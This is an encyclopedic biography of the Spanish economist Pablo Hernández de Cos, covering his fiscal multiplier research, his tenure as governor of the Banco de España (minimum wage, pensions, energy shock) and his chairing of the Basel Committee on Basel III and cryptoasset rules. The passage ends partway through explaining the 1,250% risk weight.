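# Pablo Hernández de Cos: economist, central bank governor, Basel Committee chair and BIS General Manager

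## Education and career as an economist, to 2018

Pablo Hernández de Cos (born in Madrid on 20 January 1971) is a Spanish economist and central banker. He spent most of two decades on the staff of the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, before becoming its governor in 2018, and has run the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel since July 2025. He will probably leave the BIS soon, because the euro area governments agreed on 26 November 2026 to recommend him as the next president of the European Central Bank (ECB), according to Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos as next ECB* (2026). The formal appointment should follow in December, and Christine Lagarde, the current president, leaves on 7 February 2027.

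The Banco de España, or Bank of Spain, carries out the euro area's common monetary policy in Spain, takes part in supervising Spanish banks and publishes analysis of the economy. Since Spain joined the euro, the ECB Governing Council has set interest rates. The council consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, central banks and supervisors agree minimum standards for banks, which become binding in each jurisdiction only when it makes them law. The BIS, which central banks own, provides them with banking services, does research and hosts committees, including the Basel Committee.

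Most of the dates below come from the BIS's *Biographical note* and from a faculty profile, IESE's *Hernández de Cos*.

- 1997: economist in the research department of the Banco de España
- 2004–2007: adviser to the ECB's Executive Board
- 2015–2018: Director General of Economics and Statistics, Banco de España
- June 2018–June 2024: governor of the Banco de España and member of the ECB Governing Council
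- 2019–2024: chair of the Basel Committee
- 2019–2025: chair of the Advisory Technical Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole
- 2024–2025: professor at IESE Business School, and fellow of the think tanks Bruegel and the Peterson Institute
- Since 1 July 2025: General Manager of the BIS, for a five-year term

### Studies and doctorate

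Hernández de Cos earned a degree in economics and business from CUNEF, a private college in Madrid, in 1993 and a law degree from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, in 1994. He received his doctorate from the Complutense University of Madrid in 2004, when he had worked at the Banco de España for seven years. His supervisor was the economist José Manuel González-Páramo, with whom he also published.

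Their joint articles from those years are the best clue to the subject of the thesis, and judging by the dates and names, they probably grew out of it. Most of them are about whether firms do worse when the state owns them. *Does Public Ownership Affect Business Performance?*, a November 2000 working paper by Hernández de Cos, Argimón and González-Páramo, examines this question in Spanish manufacturing using panel data, which follow the same firms over several years.

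The journal version, *Public Ownership and Business Performance in the Spanish Manufacturing Sector, 1983-1996* (Hernández de Cos, Argimón and González-Páramo, 2004), measured performance in two separate ways: relative productivity, which is how much a firm produces from its inputs, and profitability, which also depends on prices. The difference matters especially for state firms, because a company with a captive market can be profitable even when it is wasteful.

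A second difficulty is that state firms may face fewer rivals than private ones, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of ownership with that of weaker competition. González-Páramo and Hernández de Cos (2005) tried to separate the two in *The Impact of Public Ownership and Competition on Productivity*. They found that public ownership significantly lowered productivity, while privatisation and more competition raised efficiency. In studies of this kind, it is hard to rule out that governments sold their most promising firms first, which would make privatisation look better than it is. Following the same firms over time reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

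### From the research department to Director General

At the Banco de España he mostly studied public budgets. In 2001 he and seven co-authors wrote an ECB working paper on how to remove the effect of the business cycle from a government's budget balance. In 2004 he and two co-authors compared large economic models' predictions of how budgets affect prices.

From 2004 to 2007 he worked in Frankfurt as an adviser to the ECB's Executive Board, which runs the bank from day to day. This was a staff job, with no vote on interest rates. He kept up his research there, and a 2006 paper he co-wrote on Spanish fiscal policy lists an ECB address for him.

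Back in Madrid, he headed economic policy analysis at the Banco de España. He was also an ordinary member of the committee of experts that Cristóbal Montoro, finance minister in Mariano Rajoy's conservative government, asked to propose a reform of the tax system. The Spanish press called the experts *sabios* (wise men).

In 2015 he became Director General of Economics and Statistics, succeeding José Luis Malo de Molina, who had held the post since 1992. The directorate produces the bank's forecasts for the Spanish economy, the economic analysis in its annual report, and studies of policy questions. The Banco de España's online list of such publications, which includes working papers, projections and quarterly reports, has more than 3,500 items. People outside the bank listen to the head of this directorate mainly because of the forecasts. A finance minister bases a budget on an assumption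 about growth, which people can compare with the central bank's projection. When the two differ, the Director General is the official who can explain why. He held this post when Rajoy's government chose him as governor in 2018.

### How much output a euro of public spending buys

His best-documented research concerns the fiscal multiplier, the change in national output when public spending or taxes change by one euro. Cutting spending by one euro reduces output by half a euro if the spending multiplier is 0.5, and by 1.5 euros if it is 1.5. In the second case, the fall in output also lowers tax revenue, which offsets part of the saving.

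The effect of government spending on the economy is hard to measure because the economy also affects spending. Governments often spend more when the economy is weak, so a simple correlation can make spending look useless or even harmful. *The Economic Effects of Exogenous Fiscal Shocks in Spain* (de Castro Fernández and Hernández de Cos, 2006) deals with this by looking only at changes in spending that the state of the economy does not explain. Hernández de Cos wrote it with Francisco de Castro Fernández, who worked in the research department of the Banco de España. They used quarterly figures from 1980 to 2004 for public spending (consumption plus investment), taxes net of transfers such as unemployment benefit, output, prices, and the interest rate on three-year government bonds.

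Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each of the five from the past values of all five. What it fails to predict in a given quarter is a surprise. A surprise in spending can have several sources, which they write as a sum:

*u*(spending) = *a*₁·*u*(output) + *a*₂·*u*(prices) + *a*₃·*u*(interest rate) + *b*·*e*(taxes) + *e*(spending)

Each *u* is a surprise in the variable named, and each *e* is a deliberate change of policy. The last term is the one they want, and to isolate it they have to fix the four coefficients:

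- *a*₁ is zero. Governments need more than three months to approve and carry out new measures, so they cannot react to a slump within the same quarter. Nor does spending rise by itself in a slump, because unemployment benefit counts on the tax side.
- *a*₂ is −0.5. Public wages and purchases catch up with unexpected inflation only in part, so real spending falls when prices jump.
- *a*₃ is zero, since the spending figure leaves out interest on the public debt.
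- *b* is zero, on the assumption that governments decide on spending first and taxes second.

That leaves *e*(spending) = *u*(spending) + 0.5·*u*(prices), which anyone can calculate from the data. The table shows the cumulative multipliers after such a shock, meaning the total extra output up to each point divided by the total extra spending up to then.

| Time since the shock | All spending | Public consumption | Public investment |
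|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.31 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| 2 years | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.86 |
| 3 years | 1.00 | −1.75 | 1.72 |
| 4 years | 0.65 | −4.02 | 1.16 |
| 5 years | 0.26 | −8.69 | 0.69 |

Extra spending raises output at first, most of all in the third quarter, but the effect fades, and after about four years output is lower than it would have been otherwise. In the meantime, prices and interest rates rise and the budget balance worsens. The fall in output after a rise in public consumption comes mainly from the public wage bill. One explanation given in the paper is that higher public pay pushes up private pay, which cuts profits and investment. The −8.69 can't be taken literally, because shocks to public consumption die out quickly, so the later ratios probably divide by a small number.

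The paper reports the multipliers without margins of error. Its graphs show bands of one standard deviation, which cover the true value only about two times in three; economists more often use 95% bands. A margin can be calculated for one estimate, the effect within the same quarter. A surprise rise of 1% in spending raised output by 0.10%, and the reported t-ratio implies a 95% range of roughly 0.04% to 0.17%. The immediate effect is therefore fairly clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

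De Castro Fernández and Hernández de Cos also found that after a tax rise, public spending went up within two quarters and stayed up for four years. The budget balance improved, but the gain disappeared after about three years, and output fell in the medium term. They concluded that a government that raises taxes to close a deficit may fail, and may even end up with a larger one. Higher direct taxes clearly reduced output in the medium term, while higher indirect taxes, such as VAT, had no clear effect. Hernández de Cos later sat on a tax reform committee, a role that involves weighing direct against indirect taxes.

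They also examined how Spain's own fiscal consolidation had affected growth. Spain had eliminated its deficit, which was 6.6% of GDP in 1995, by 2003, mostly by restraining spending. They estimated that fiscal policy shocks since 1996 had added a negligible 0.08 percentage points a year to growth. They published a journal version, *The economic effects of fiscal policy*, in 2008, as Spain was entering a far worse slump than any in their data.

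### Good times and bad

The first model could not show whether spending had a different effect in that slump, because it gives a single multiplier for all conditions. In *Fiscal multipliers in turbulent times*, first circulated in 2013, Hernández de Cos and Moral-Benito (2016) called the search for one multiplier "probably an ill-posed one" and let the effect of spending depend on the state of the economy. They followed work on the United States by Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who had found a multiplier near zero in expansions and between 1.5 and 2 in recessions.

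Models of this type have two sets of coefficients, one for each state, and apply a blend of them to each quarter. A quarter deep in crisis might count as 95% turbulent, and a middling one as 50%. Hernández de Cos and Moral-Benito found that the multiplier was larger in recessions and when banks were under stress, but much smaller, or even negative, when the public finances were weak. They then combined the three conditions into one index of turmoil using principal component analysis, which weights the three series so that the index captures as much as possible of what they have in common. With that index, the multiplier was 1.4 in turbulent times and 0.6 in tranquil ones. Their abstract gives no margin of error for either estimate, so the gap of 0.8 may be less certain than it looks.

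The two papers' results are not fully consistent. A model that ignores the state of the economy should give roughly an average of the effects in good and bad times, and Spain had more good years than bad between 1980 and 2004. The figure should therefore be around 1 or lower, but the first paper has 1.3. Differences in the data, or in the number of quarters over which each paper adds up the effects, could explain the gap.

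### A cut of €1 billion

In the 2006 estimates, each €1 billion cut in Spanish government spending reduces output by a cumulative €1.31 billion over the first year and €1.33 billion over two years. The cumulative loss falls to €0.26 billion over five years because output in the model has by then recovered and overshot. In the later estimates, the loss is €1.4 billion in a crisis and €0.6 billion in calm times.

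What the government cuts seems to matter even more than when it cuts. Each €1 billion cut from public investment lowers output by €1.86 billion over two years, while the same cut to public consumption raises output by €0.33 billion.

The example also shows where the estimates are weakest as a guide to austerity. In 2012 Spain had a recession, a banking crisis and strained public finances at the same time. The first two raise the multiplier and the third lowers it, so the 1.4 depends on how the index weighs them. The 2006 paper also models a cut as the mirror image of an increase, while acknowledging good reasons to doubt that the real economy is so symmetrical.

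### Too few crises

Critics of such estimates mainly object that spending reacts to the economy and that one country provides too few episodes to learn from. The 2006 paper addresses the first objection by assuming that no government can respond within three months. This assumption is reasonable, and the result held in most tests. The one-year multiplier stayed at 1.31 when taxes were put before spending, and it was 1.30 without the assumed reaction to prices. But the assumption does not account for news of spending changes before they happen. If firms hear of a cut in the spring and stop hiring, but the money stops only in the autumn, the model dates the shock too late.

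The second complaint is harder to answer. When de Castro Fernández and Hernández de Cos ran their model on 1992–2004 alone, the effects on output became much smaller and mostly insignificant. They put little weight on this result because they had so few observations. It may also reflect what the later paper reported, since most of those years were calm. The later paper blends the two states, so every quarter adds some information about both. This is better than cutting a short sample in half, but it cannot make up for a lack of banking crises in the data. This kind of model also tends to assume that the economy stays in the state it started in. Later work on Spain relaxed that assumption by allowing a recession to end after the government spends the money.

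The obvious remedy is to study more countries, which adds recessions to the data and may sharpen the estimates, as the American research organisation NBER argues in its summary of Auerbach and Gorodnichenko's follow-up work. Amendola (2023), in *Public Consumption Multipliers in Slack and Good Periods*, did this for nine euro area countries from 1999 to 2018. He found an average multiplier of about 1.3 for public consumption, and clear evidence that it changes with the amount of slack in the economy. That supports the main idea of the paper with Moral-Benito. It fits less well with the 2006 figures for public consumption, which start at 0.67 and turn negative within two years, though a nine-country average need not hold for Spain.

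## Governor of the Banco de España, 2018–2024

In Spain the king appoints the governor of the central bank on the prime minister's proposal. The economy minister must first present the candidate to a committee of Congress, but the committee has no veto. The candidate has to be a Spaniard with recognised expertise in money or banking. The governor serves a single six-year term, which the government can end early only on narrow grounds, such as permanent incapacity or a serious breach of duty.

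Rajoy's government proposed Hernández de Cos on 28 May 2018, and Román Escolano, the economy minister, defended the choice in Congress. The king signed the decree appointing him on 30 May, with effect from 11 June (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 351/2018, de 30 de mayo*, 2018). Congress voted Rajoy out on 1 June, so Hernández de Cos took office under the Socialist Pedro Sánchez.

The appointment caused no quarrel, although it came in the last week of Rajoy's government. According to The Corner's *Hernández de Cos ends term at Bank of Spain*, Rajoy's People's Party (PP) and the Socialists (PSOE) had long had an unwritten deal that the party in power picked the governor and the main opposition party picked the deputy. Further left, Unidos Podemos called him a hawk, someone who leans towards tight policy, but thought his technical credentials impeccable. His predecessor, Linde (2018),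 said in *Intervención de Luis María Linde* that the appointment had been well received by people of different political positions and by the ECB Governing Council. When *El País* asked about his unusual start, Hernández de Cos (2019) answered in *Entrevista del gobernador con el diario El País* that a governor's term should outlast a government's so that the governor can show independence from governments of any party.

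### What the office allows

The governor of the Banco de España has limited formal power over interest rates and bank supervision. The ECB Governing Council sets interest rates, and the governor is one of its members. The governors from the five largest euro area economies share four votes in rotation, so the Spanish governor speaks at every meeting but has no vote one month in five. The ECB has directly supervised the largest banks since 2014, with teams that include Banco de España inspectors. The Banco de España still supervises the smaller banks itself.

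Hernández de Cos (2018), in *Taking up of office by the Governor of the Banco de España*, disputed the view that the bank's role was shrinking. He told his staff to put most of their effort into influencing European decisions. He also aimed to spot risks to the economy early and warn about them.

A governor can only warn and advise on taxes, wages and pensions, as Hernández de Cos did on the 2019 budget. The government planned to cut the deficit to 1.3% of GDP, while the bank had forecast 2.4% before the new measures were known. Hernández de Cos (2019), in *Comparecencia ante la Comisión de Presupuestos del Congreso de los Diputados*, pointed out that most analysts expected more than 2%, and that a cut as large as the government's would itself slow growth. Congress rejected the budget the following month for unrelated reasons, and the deficit was around 3%.

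### Interest rates from −0.4% to 4%

The ECB's main instrument in these years was the deposit rate, which banks earn on money they leave overnight with the central bank. When the rate is negative, banks pay to leave money there. The ECB also bought bonds on a large scale, which lowers longer-term interest rates.

| Date | Decision | Deposit rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Hernández de Cos joins the council | −0.40% |
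| 12 September 2019 | Rate cut; bond purchases to resume at €20 billion a month | −0.50% |
| 18 March 2020 | Pandemic purchases of €750 billion, which the council later raised to €1,850 billion | −0.50% |
| 21 July 2022 | First increase in eleven years | 0.00% |
| 15 December 2022 | Fourth increase | 2.00% |
| 14 September 2023 | Tenth increase in a row | 4.00% |
| 6 June 2024 | First cut | 3.75% |

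The ECB does not publish individual votes, so only his public statements show his positions. In his first report to a committee of Congress as governor, *Appearance by the Governor of the Banco de España* (Hernández de Cos, 2018), he credited the ECB's measures with adding 2.3% to Spanish GDP and 1.4% to consumer prices between 2014 and 2018. He expected inflation to keep moving towards the ECB's goal of just under 2%, and he backed a "very gradual" return to normal policy.

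By January 2019 the ECB had stopped adding to its bond holdings, but Hernández de Cos told the budget committee that policy was still markedly expansionary. It relied on a promise not to raise rates before the summer and on reinvesting the money from maturing bonds. He also acknowledged that weaker growth had delayed the recovery of underlying inflation. He and the ECB had expected policy to return to normal, but in September the council cut the rate and resumed buying bonds. He publicly defended the package within days. This does not sound much like the hawk that Unidos Podemos had expected, a label that better fits his views on public debt.

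He had also told Congress in 2018 that the euro area needed some common fiscal insurance, so that monetary policy would not be the only tool in a severe crisis. After the pandemic brought such a crisis, EU governments agreed in July 2020 to borrow €750 billion jointly, a one-off measure that partly met his request.

When inflation rose, he said in May 2022 that a first interest rate increase could follow soon after the end of bond purchases, and that later ones should be gradual. The council went faster, raising rates by half a point in July and then twice by three-quarters of a point. In the spring of 2024 he said that a first cut in June was likely if inflation kept falling as forecast. The council cut rates on 6 June, five days before he left office.

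### The minimum wage

In 2018 the Socialists and Podemos agreed to raise the minimum wage by 22.3%, according to Funcas, a research foundation of the Spanish savings banks. In January 2019 it rose from €735.90 to €900 a month, in fourteen payments a year.

In his October appearance, Hernández de Cos told Congress that minimum wage increases tend to have a negative but limited effect on total employment. He said the harm falls on groups such as unskilled young people and older workers, so the wage should reflect what the affected workers produce. According to GPA's *Head of Spain's Central Bank* (2018), a report for payroll managers, he had told journalists by mid-November that the rise would reduce employment by 0.8%, or about 150,000 jobs.

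The figure came from his staff. Lacuesta, Izquierdo and Puente (2019), in *Un análisis del impacto de la subida del salario mínimo interprofesional*, estimated how an 8% rise in 2017 had changed low-paid workers' chances of keeping their jobs, and applied the result to 2019. They warned that the new rise was far larger than any they had data for. The 0.8% was the top of their estimate and covered only full-time employees, but the governor gave a round number without either qualification. The government criticised the forecast, and Óscar Arce, the bank's head of research, defended the method as backed by a prestigious academic publication, according to Homes Abroad's *Bank of Spain improves economic growth outlook for 2019*.

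The trade union confederation Comisiones Obreras (CCOO) replied in the spring with *La subida del salario mínimo en 2019* (2019), which used labour force survey data that follow the same people from one quarter to the next. Among people with little education, employees were as likely as before to keep their jobs in the first quarter of 2019, and the unemployed were no less likely to find one. CCOO argued that the damage should already have been visible, since half of the affected workers were on temporary contracts and the rest were cheap to dismiss.

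CCOO also rejected tying the minimum wage to the productivity of the lowest paid, arguing that a firm's output comes from its whole staff and its equipment, so nobody can say how much of it one cleaner or waiter produces. By the union's figures, Spanish productivity was 97% of the average in European countries with a minimum wage, but the Spanish minimum was only 75% of theirs. The union thought firms could pay the difference out of profits. In the standard economic version of this argument, a higher minimum need not reduce employment where employers have enough power to hold wages below what workers are worth to them.

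AIReF, Spain's independent fiscal watchdog, seemed to settle the matter in the union's favour. It had forecast much smaller losses than the bank, and in May 2019 it said even that forecast had been too pessimistic, according to CEMICAL (2019), a labour mediation body for Catalan local government.

#### The 2021 study

The bank returned to the question once individual social security records for 2019 became available. In *Los efectos del salario mínimo interprofesional en el empleo*, Barceló, Izquierdo and colleagues (2021) compared contracts paying up to €1,250 a month, counted in twelve payments, with those paying €1,251 to €1,350. They set the first group's limit above the new minimum, which was €1,050 on the same basis, so that workers whose pay rose to the minimum or slightly above it would not be counted as job losses.

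For each month *t*, they calculated the difference between the two groups' growth over the previous year, where *L* is the number of contracts:

*β*(*t*) = [ln *L*(low, *t*) − ln *L*(low, *t* − 12)] − [ln *L*(next, *t*) − ln *L*(next, *t* − 12)]

The low-paid group had grown more slowly for years, by a fairly steady margin of about 5 percentage points. Assuming that margin would have stayed the same without the new minimum wage, any change in it measures the effect. The margin widened from 6.4 points in December 2018 to 15.7 points a year later, which suggests an employment loss of about 10%. Other pay bands gave losses of between 6% and 11%. The affected workers made up about a tenth of all employees, so total employment was 0.6% to 1.1% lower than it would otherwise have been. The press, including The Local, a news site for foreigners in Spain, reported this as 98,000 to 180,000 jobs.

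| Source | Period of the data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banco de España | Before the rise | Up to 0.8% of full-time employees |
| AIReF | Before the rise | 24,000 jobs, or 0.15% of full-time employment |
| BBVA Research | Before the rise | 75,000 to 195,000 fewer jobs over two years |
| CCOO | First quarter of 2019 | No visible loss |
| AIReF, 2020 study | 2019 | 19,000 to 33,000 jobs |
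| Barceló and colleagues | 2019 | 0.6% to 1.1% of all employees |

The full year's data weaken CCOO's argument about timing, because the gap between the two groups kept widening through 2019. An analysis that stopped in March would have missed most of the effect. Still, the bank's estimate is more than four times AIReF's for the same year. AIReF used averages for groups of workers defined by region, industry, age and sex, which combine people who were affected with people who were not.

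Barceló and colleagues called their result an upper bound. If an employer cut someone's hours but kept the monthly pay the same, the full-time equivalent wage could rise above €1,250, and the job would appear to have been lost. They also warned that the lowest-paid workers move in and out of work more often than those paid slightly more, which can exaggerate the effect. When they used higher pay bands for the comparison, the gap was not steady even before 2019, so they discarded those results.

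They then followed individual workers. After the 2019 rise, an affected full-time worker was 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Workers over 45 fared worst, while younger ones often moved to part-time jobs. But the same method gives 3.5 to 4.9 points for the 2017 rise, which was only about a third as large. One would expect the bigger rise to harm each affected worker more. The 2017 rise reached fewer and lower-paid workers, who may have been more vulnerable, but part of the estimate may also reflect something other than the minimum wage. Comparisons between the two rises are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, even though the forecast of 0.8% fell within the later range.

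Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister, objected to the words "job destruction". Williamson reports in *Minimum wage increase in Spain caused job losses* that she said a decline in growth is not the same as making existing jobs disappear. Her point is fair for the comparison between pay bands, which cannot separate dismissals from jobs that firms never created, but it does not address the results for individuals, some of whom lost jobs they already had.

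Neither side's figures settle whether the rise was a good idea. CCOO estimated that it benefited 1.2 million employees and that the total wage bill would grow by almost €1.6 billion even after 24,000 job losses. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that they left such gains out of their study. The government kept raising the minimum wage, which reached €1,221 in 2026, 66% above its 2018 level, according to the think tank Civismo (2026). Díaz now argues that higher pay creates jobs, as the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2025) reported from a meeting in Geneva. Spanish employment has grown strongly, but that doesn't show how much it would have grown with a lower minimum wage.

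### Pensions

The pension dispute was about who should pay for an ageing population. Reforms in 2011 and 2013 had raised the retirement age, tied new pensions to life expectancy, and replaced inflation-linked increases with an index that depended on the system's finances. While the system was in deficit, the index limited increases to 0.25% a year. With inflation at 2%, a pension would lose about 29% of its purchasing power over twenty years.

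Pensioners protested, and Rajoy's government was already retreating from the index in the spring of 2018. That October Hernández de Cos told Congress that a return to inflation-linked pensions would add more than 3% of GDP to annual spending by 2050. If Spain abandoned the index, he said, new revenue or other savings should cover the cost, and some automatic mechanism should keep the system in balance.

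Sánchez's government restored the link between pensions and inflation in 2021 and chose to raise revenue. José Luis Escrivá, the minister for social security, introduced an extra payroll contribution from 2023 and higher contributions on large salaries. Under his reform, AIReF also checks projected pension costs against a ceiling every three years, and contributions rise automatically if the costs are too high. The first check, in 2025, did not trigger an increase.

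So the government met some of the governor's conditions, at least on paper. But in his farewell remarks in 2024, he said that the latest reform had increased the pension system's shortfall, according to The Corner. The remaining disagreement is partly about forecasts of growth, immigration and employment up to 2050, which nobody can check yet, and partly about who should bear the cost. The 2013 index put most of it on pensioners, while Escrivá's reform put more of it on workers and employers.

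### Sharing the cost of the energy shock

The same question became more urgent in 2022. Spain imports most of its oil and gas, so when their prices soared, the country as a whole became poorer. Higher wages could shift the loss from workers to firms, and higher prices could shift it back, but neither could eliminate it. Hernández de Cos feared that workers and firms would each try to recover their full loss at the other's expense, driving inflation up further.

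He proposed an incomes pact (*pacto de rentas*) in which, over several years, firms would accept lower profit margins and workers pay increases below inflation. He advised against automatic inflation clauses in wage agreements, and he wanted pensioners and public employees to bear part of the burden, with protection for people on low incomes. The bank included the proposal in its annual report for 2021, which he presented to a committee of Congress on 1 June 2022 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022).

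The unions did not object to sharing the loss, but they thought workers were already carrying more than their share. Prices rose by 8.4% on average in 2022, while collective agreements raised pay by about 3%. The unions therefore wanted inflation clauses, which Hernández de Cos advised against and employers refused. The government left pensions out of any bargain and raised them by 8.5% in 2023.

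In May 2023 unions and employers did reach a deal on pay. They recommended increases of 4% for that year and 3% for each of the next two, with up to one extra point a year if inflation was higher. This was close to what he had suggested for wages, but the deal contained no commitment on profits and left pensioners out. Inflation had fallen sharply by then, mostly because energy had become cheaper. The spiral he feared did not develop, but energy prices were falling so fast that it might not have developed even without an agreement.

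### The European Systemic Risk Board

Hernández de Cos became chair of the Basel Committee in March 2019 and chair of the Advisory Technical Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board in July of that year. He also sat on the board's Steering Committee, according to a biography from SUERF, a European association for monetary and financial research.

The EU set up the board after the financial crisis. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive them must act or explain why they have not. The technical committee, made up of experts from central banks and supervisors, prepares the analysis behind these decisions. While he chaired the committee, the board recommended in May 2020 that financial firms hold back dividends during the pandemic, and in September 2022 it issued its first general warning about the EU's financial system. The full board made these decisions,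 and there is no good way to isolate his influence on them.

### Longer terms, and an empty chair

In December 2020 he proposed that future governors serve eight years instead of six, as members of the ECB's Executive Board already do, and that parliament have a larger role in choosing them. A Spanish parliament lasts at most four years, so a prime minister who governs for two full parliaments can pick two governors under the six-year rule, but would usually pick only one if terms were eight years. Parliament's role is small. In his own case, a committee heard from the minister before he was appointed by decree.

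The rules had not changed when his term ended on 11 June 2024. Carlos Cuerpo, the economy minister, praised Hernández de Cos's "excellent work", according to The Corner, but the government had no successor ready. Margarita Delgado, the deputy governor, ran the bank for almost three months, until Escrivá moved directly from Sánchez's cabinet to become governor on 6 September. The PP objected to a serving minister taking the job, and the old arrangement between the two parties broke down, so the government chose the new deputy governor as well.

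## Chair of the Basel Committee, 2019–2024

Hernández de Cos succeeded Stefan Ingves, governor of the Swedish central bank, as chair of the Basel Committee in March 2019. The appointment was for three years and took effect immediately, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper. A chair may serve two such terms, which would have kept him in the post until March 2025, but his term as governor ended first, according to Central Banking's *Riksbank's Thedéen to be next Basel Committee chair*. He gave up the chair when he left the Banco de España in June 2024. On 13 May the Basel Committee (2024) had announced that Erik Thedéen, who had also succeeded Ingves at the Swedish central bank, would take over on 11 June.

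### How the committee makes a standard

The committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. Their experts draft a proposal in working groups, and the committee publishes it for banks and others to comment on. On a contentious subject, it may revise the draft and consult again. The members then have to agree by consensus. A major standard also needs the endorsement of the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, the oversight body that appoints the chair. Finally, each jurisdiction has to put the standard into its own law or regulations.

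Most problems arise at this last stage. In *Trust, digitalisation and banking*, Hernández de Cos (2022) described the committee's decisions as "soft law", which the members have promised to implement. The committee's secretary general, Esho (2025), pointed out in *Just get it done* that the committee has no legal power to force compliance or impose penalties, so it relies on peer review. Members volunteer for an assessment, and the committee publishes any differences between their rules and the standard, with a judgment of how much each one matters. Investors can then consider these differences when comparing banks.

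The chair runs the meetings, guides the work between them, reports to the oversight body and speaks for the committee in public. He has a good deal of influence over what the members discuss and when they settle it. But he cannot overrule a member or make a country adopt what it has agreed to, so much of the job is persuasion. In the same 2022 speech, Hernández de Cos told a European audience that he trusted the EU to implement the remaining standards fully and soon, and that more delays and deviations could cast doubt on its commitment to global cooperation. The EU later introduced some further delays and deviations.

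### The last part of Basel III

The committee had finished almost all of Basel III before Hernández de Cos became chair. The standards of 2010 to 2014 raised the amount and quality of capital and introduced liquidity rules, and every member has implemented them. The final package, from 2017 to 2019, concerns how banks measure risk. His main job was therefore to get members to implement the final package.

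A bank's required capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Large banks may calculate many of the risk weights with their own models, and in the financial crisis investors stopped believing the results. The final package therefore includes an output floor, which sets a bank's risk-weighted assets at no less than 72.5% of the total from the committee's standard formulas. Suppose the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, the bank needs €4 billion of capital without the floor and €5.8 billion with it.

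In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the governors and heads of supervision delayed the start of the package from 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2023, and the full output floor from 2027 to 2028. They wanted to free staff at banks and supervisory authorities to deal with the emergency. The decision did not change existing capital requirements, and the delays that followed were much longer.

In February 2024, Hernández de Cos reported in *Two truths and a myth in banking regulation* that about a third of the member jurisdictions had implemented all or most of the package. According to Esho, the rules on credit and operational risk were in force in more than 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of October 2025. That is progress, but the count weights all jurisdictions equally, and those without the rules in force included the United States and the United Kingdom, which have many of the world's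 largest banks.

| Jurisdiction | The final Basel III package |
|---|---|
| EU | Mostly in force since January 2025, with temporary concessions on the output floor; market risk rules postponed to 2027 |
| UK | Starts in January 2027, with an extra year for banks' own market risk models |
| US | No final rule at the start of 2026; regulators proposed one in July 2023 and then set out to write a milder version |

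The American delay also led the EU and the UK to postpone rules, because their banks would otherwise have faced stricter requirements than American competitors. Each country's willingness to go ahead depends on what it expects the others to do, and a chair has few ways to change that.

Hernández de Cos was impatient with the reasons given for delaying the reforms. In the 2024 speech he listed some he had heard over the years: low interest rates, high interest rates, elections, the pandemic, geopolitics and, "perhaps most ironically", the weakness of the banks themselves. He considered the pandemic delay pragmatic. He thought the committee had been generous in allowing nine years to phase in the first set of reforms and eleven for the rest.

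### Does more capital mean less lending?

Banks mainly object that higher capital requirements reduce lending. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders, so bank managers tend to see equity as an expensive way to fund a loan. A bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets just meets an 8% requirement. If the requirement rises to 10%, the bank must either find another €2 billion, from new shares or retained profits, or shrink its risk-weighted assets to €80 billion, in which case some borrowers will lose their loans. American banks fought the 2023 proposal on these grounds, and Reuters' *Basel chair urges banks to fully implement capital rules* (2024) described the United States as the main source of resistance to the package.

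Hernández de Cos replied that people often misunderstand what capital is. It is a source of funding that a bank can lend, just as it lends its deposits, rather than money kept in a vault. A capital requirement limits how much of its lending the bank can finance with debt. He pointed out that bank lending had grown in most jurisdictions since Basel III began, and that banks with more capital tend to pay less for their debt. According to an ECB analysis he cited, the final package would have a modest and temporary cost to European GDP and bring a lasting gain in resilience.

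He weighed these costs against the cost of crises, which have typically left output about 10% lower for a long time. Without Basel III, he said, some banks would have had leverage ratios below 1.4%. A 1.4% fall in the value of its assets would make such a bank insolvent.

The growth in lending is the weakest evidence here, because lending usually grows with the economy and might have grown faster under looser rules. The link between capital and cheap debt is suggestive, but well-run banks may have both for other reasons. The ECB analysis makes the right comparison, between the economy with and without the reforms, but its result depends on how often crises occur in the model. In his lecture *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, Hernández de Cos (2026) accepted that some studies find less lending by some banks in the short term. The banks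 therefore seem to be partly right about the transition but probably wrong about the long run.

They also overestimated how much capital they would need. In 2017 the median large bank expected the final package to raise its minimum requirement by about 8%, and some expected 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024 the median estimate was roughly zero. Esho thinks some banks inflated their figures and some changed their portfolios. The second explanation partly supports the banks' argument, because a bank that drops a type of loan to avoid a higher requirement has cut that type of lending.

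### Cryptoassets

Unlike Basel III, the standard on cryptoassets was developed almost entirely while he was chair. The committee published a discussion paper in December 2019, consulted in 2021 and again in 2022, and issued the standard in December 2022. Hernández de Cos (2022), in *International cooperation in a world of digitalisation*, put cryptoassets at less than 0.15% of banks' total exposures at the end of 2021. He wanted rules anyway, because the market could grow quickly and the committee had found at least 20 ways banks could become exposed to it.

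The Basel Committee's rule text (2024) requires banks to classify their cryptoassets and keep checking that the classification still holds. Group 1 contains digital versions of traditional assets such as bonds, as well as stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. To qualify, both must meet conditions on legal rights, the safety of the network and the regulation of everyone involved, and a stablecoin also needs a reliable way of holding its value. Group 1 assets generally need about as much capital as their traditional equivalents. All other cryptoassets go into Group 2, where the standard risk weight is 1,250%, though some heavily traded tokens get a different treatment that gives limited credit for hedges.

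The figure of 1,250% looks arbitrary until one multiplies it by the minimum capital ratio of 8%:

€1 of exposure × 1,250% × 8% = €1 of capital

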